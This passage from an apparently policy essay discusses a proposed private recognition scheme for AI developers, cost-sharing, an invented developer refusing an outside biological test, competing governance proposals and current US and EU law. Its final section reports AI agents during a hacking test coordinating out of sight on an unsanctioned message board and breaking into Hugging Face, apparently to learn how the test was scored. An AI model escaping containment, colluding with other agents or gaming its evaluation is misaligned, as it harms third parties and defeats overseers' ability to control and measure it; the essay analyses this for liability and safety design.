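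The full limit returns within two working days after the tester signs the statement, with no vote and no new entry fee. The Supreme Court objected to the Associated Press letting its members vote on whether to admit a competitor. An automatic return also prevents the owners from keeping a rival waiting after it has done what they asked.

### Who pays

New York and Illinois have both planned to charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of running their AI laws. Neither the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* nor the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version of its Act, specifies whether the shares should be equal or based on revenue. The choice would matter a great deal to a small company. Suppose the recognition scheme costs $30 million a year and has four participants, including Larch, the invented developer from earlier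 examples.

| | Annual revenue | Equal share | Share by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $60 billion | $7.5 million | $18 million |
| Birch | $30 billion | $7.5 million | $9 million |
| Cedar | $9 billion | $7.5 million | $2.7 million |
| Larch | $1 billion | $7.5 million | $0.3 million |

Splitting the scheme's costs equally would take 0.75 per cent of Larch's revenue, sixty times the proportion it would take of Alder's. The Suffolk lost about half its banks after charging small ones far more than it cost to sort their notes, so splitting costs by revenue seems wiser. But Alder would then pay 60 per cent of the bill and could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a decision. The scheme could protect itself by requiring a year's notice from any company that leaves and keeping a year's costs in reserve.

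Each developer also pays its own tester. The scheme charges no fines. One reason is a complaint, which Thomas mentions, that FINRA has a conflict of interest in spending the fines it collects.

### Larch declines a biological test

One of the agreed tests measures how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon if its safeguards were switched off. On 2 March, Larch releases a new model without filing a statement for this test. The compliance officer writes the next day and gives Larch until 2 April.

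Larch replies on 20 March that it will not take the test, because its own staff have run a similar one and found little danger, and because it does not want to give an outsider an unguarded copy of the model, which somebody might steal. The second reason deserves an answer, but the first is weak, because the scheme requires an outside tester so that nobody has to take the developer's word.

On 2 April, the scheme cuts the limit for agents running on the new model to $50. Larch appeals on 10 April, which suspends the next cut, and the panel hears both sides on 24 April. On 8 May it decides that Larch must have the model tested, but that the compliance officer should have offered to send the tester to Larch. The Illinois law similarly lets a developer restrict the notes auditors take and insist that they work on its premises. The panel gives Larch another 21 days.

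The tester works on Larch's own computers and signs the statement on 26 May. Two days later, the limit goes back to $500. For eight weeks, Larch's new agents could not buy anything that cost more than $50. This would have annoyed customers who wanted to book hotels, but it was unlikely to ruin the company. If Larch had refused again, those agents would have lost recognition altogether on 29 May, and Larch could have regained it at any time by having the model tested.

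The owners agreed to the general rule months earlier, after inviting comments from everyone it would affect. Once the compliance officer has written to Larch, the owners must stay out of the case. Their employees can't read Larch's reply, which describes its security and perhaps its next release. The owners can't speak to the panel, decide how far to cut the limit, or replace the compliance officer, whom only the scheme's independent directors can dismiss. They also can't tell customers what is happening. If a Cedar salesman phoned a hotel chain to warn that Larch's agents were about to lose recognition, Larch's lawyers would have good evidence that the owners wanted Larch's business.

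Antitrust law still applies to the scheme even if the owners are kept out of the case, because the rule itself is an agreement between competitors. But keeping them out makes it easier to believe that they adopted the rule for safety, especially if Alder has received the same letter when it was late.

### Four degrees of public backing

The scheme is a private club, so its owners could still rewrite all these rules. Governments could give such a body more power and supervise it more closely. Ball and Thomas each propose a way to do this. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes another, which Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

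| | Who can exclude whom | Who checks the excluder | What protects small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private club | The club can refuse a developer its own services | An appeal panel, then the courts | Antitrust law and the club's own rules |
| Ball | A licensed certifier can end a developer's protection from some lawsuits | A government commission | A choice of certifiers, or of none |
| Thomas | An industry body can suspend a model or bar its developer from operating | A government agency, then the courts | Independent directors, public comment and the agency's veto |
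| Hadfield | A licensed regulator can withdraw the approval a developer needs | The government that licenses it | A choice of regulators and rules on conflicts of interest |

Ball's certifiers would publish safety and security standards and audit each developer once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer over harm that a user caused by misusing its model. If a fraudster used Larch's model to cheat pensioners, for example, the pensioners could sue the fraudster but not Larch. Larch would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or deceitfully, or if the certifier found it was breaking the standards.

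This gives a private body something valuable to withhold, which developers have so far struggled to create for themselves. The protection's value depends on how much developers fear being sued. Ball notes that most injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, and a developer that expects to settle cheaply has little reason to join. The pensioners would also give up a remedy to give developers this incentive. Ball allows that lawmakers might limit the protection, for example to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage.

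To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would let the commission revoke a certifier's licence, and every developer with that certifier would then lose its protection. Alder would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier that was careless about Birch. Thomas objects that this pressure is weak if a certifier has only a few members, as Ball's specialised certifiers for start-ups or open-weight models might. The commission might also hesitate to punish careful developers for another company's fault, although Ball intends this power only for cases of serious misconduct.

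Thomas wants Congress to require developers to join the Frontier Model Forum if they exceed thresholds for measures such as computing power, revenue or research spending. The Forum would become the industry's self-regulatory body, funded by members' fees. Its board would include a representative of every member and independent directors approved by a new government agency. The agency would have the final say over rules and punishments.

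Thomas's example also concerns a biological test. A model that scores above a threshold must go through further tests before release, and if the results are inadequate, the developer must fix the problem or withhold the model. If the developer releases the model without finishing the process, the body can suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. Larch would face the loss of its product instead of a $50 limit. An agency with power to review and reverse such decisions would also provide roughly the supervision that American courts require before exempting competitors from antitrust law.

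Thomas is less worried about large developers writing rules against small ones, because compliance would cost little compared with the billions it takes to build a frontier model. That is a fair response to concerns about expensive rules, but a rule requiring developers to be able to recall a model within an hour would exclude open-weight models no matter how much their developers spent. Public comment would at least reveal this problem before the rule took effect. The body would have only about a dozen members, and Thomas accepts that their influence calls for strong independent directors and an agency willing to intervene.

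Under Hadfield's proposal, the government would set the required outcomes, and licensed private regulators would compete to work out how to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. For biology, the required outcome might be that a model gives a terrorist group no more help in developing a weapon than existing tools do. If Larch thought one regulator's test put its model at risk of theft, it could hire another with a safer method. Developers would have no formal role in writing the requirements, though a regulator that earned most of its income from Alder might be reluctant to upset Alder.

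Hadfield argues that a government can judge results even when it doesn't understand the technology, and that a regulator will stay honest if it can lose its licence and all its customers. This works well for self-driving cars, because anyone can count crashes, but with biological weapons a poor regulator might keep its licence until there was a disaster. Thomas points out that a government that wanted to check sooner would have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the work it had delegated.

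Thomas's body would have the most power to exclude and would be the most closely supervised, and it seems the best suited to deciding whether a dangerous model can be sold. It would also need an act of Congress, whereas Ball designed his proposal so that a single state could adopt it. Until a legislature acts, developers can set up only the private club, which is a good reason to keep the club's penalties mild.

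### Laws in force and on the way

None of the American measures adopted by December 2026 gives a private body the power to deny a developer access to anything, but they create records that a facility could use.

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers how they use outside assessors. Each time they release a model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply while involving them very little, as long as it disclosed this.

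New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill was not specific enough, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments she signed in March brought it closer to California's law. The Act makes the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, responsible for enforcement. A large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The department can charge a developer without one $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That would cost Larch $365,000 a year, less than 0.04 per cent of its revenue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time a developer fails to follow its own safety framework and up to $3 million each time after that.

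Illinois will require a similar statement from 2027 and a yearly independent audit from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond what California and New York require. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents and will report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety section, including the requirement to follow the developer's own framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

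An auditor in Illinois could report that Larch had skipped a biological test it promised in its framework, but could not stop Larch from selling the model. Larch could also have written a framework that relied on its own staff for that test. A recognition scheme could accept the audit as evidence that Larch generally keeps its promises. The scheme would still need a separate statement for each model, because a developer may release several between audits.

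Hadfield finds it striking that America had no system for registering AI models. New York and Illinois are now introducing registers, but these will list developers rather than individual models, and customers will not have to check them. Hadfield would penalise businesses that bought an unregistered model, so that suspending a model's registration would quickly cut off its sales.

The federal government relies on developers' cooperation. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for examining certain models for up to 30 days before a developer gave them to other trusted partners. The arrangement covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency judges to have advanced hacking abilities, so a biological test like Larch's falls outside it. The order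 expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Several leading companies were already submitting models for federal security testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The European Union's AI Act lets private bodies keep some products off the market, but not general-purpose models as such. Before a company can sell certain high-risk systems, such as AI in some medical devices, it needs a certificate from a "notified body", often a government-approved private company. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the company corrects the fault by a suitable deadline. The notified body has to give reasons, and the company must be able to appeal. The rules for medical devices will not apply until August 2027 at the earliest, but they would make a good template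 for a recognition scheme.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but only the Commission can restrict it or have it withdrawn. Private organisations have more influence over the details. Hadfield notes that the Act relies heavily on industry standards bodies to spell out what a company must do.

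### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court seems not to have ruled by early December.

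OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test. At a shared site, Larch would supply the model and somebody else would run it, so a victim would probably sue both. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care to prevent a harm it could have foreseen. After the Hugging Face attack, a test operator would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an escape. An operator can leave a test model connected to the internet by mistake, as Anthropic's outside partner did.

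Ball thinks few people would dispute that a developer should be liable if its model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers, and the protection from lawsuits he proposes would not cover this. But he is writing about developers' own tests and does not discuss a separate operator. New York's law allows a developer to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. Larch would therefore blame the site's security, and the site's operator would blame Larch for not revealing what the model could do.

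The site and Larch could settle much of this beforehand by contract. The site would pay for harm caused by its own setup, and Larch would pay if it had knowingly concealed a dangerous ability. The contract would not bind the victims, who could still sue either company. Suppose an escaped model does $40 million of damage because of a mistake at the site, which has $25 million of insurance and almost no money of its own. The victims could win in court and still be left nearly $15 million short. The site's owners should guarantee the rest, since they chose the operator and would otherwise benefit from setting up a company too poor to pay.

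This would give the owners a financial reason to insist on careful testing, though it would not penalize them for admitting an unsafe developer. It might also tempt the site's operators to choose easier tests, because a model that is barely trying to hack is less likely to escape. That is another reason for a separate committee to write the tests.

A facility cannot rely on the law to ensure that accidents are reported. Under California's definitions, a break-in that injured nobody would be a reportable "critical safety incident" only in narrow circumstances, such as a cyberattack that caused more than $1 billion of damage, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The European AI Act generally does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes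 place in real-world conditions, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a simulation that leaked onto the internet meets that exception. The site's contract should therefore require it to tell the victim immediately and the other participants within a day.

The biological test carries a different risk, because an unguarded model may give answers that would help somebody make a weapon. If somebody used a leaked transcript this way, no insurance policy could cover the damage. Thomas expects developers to discount this kind of liability, since a large enough catastrophe would leave them unable to pay. The site would do better to run the test on computers with no internet connection and keep only the answers the tester needs to support its conclusions.
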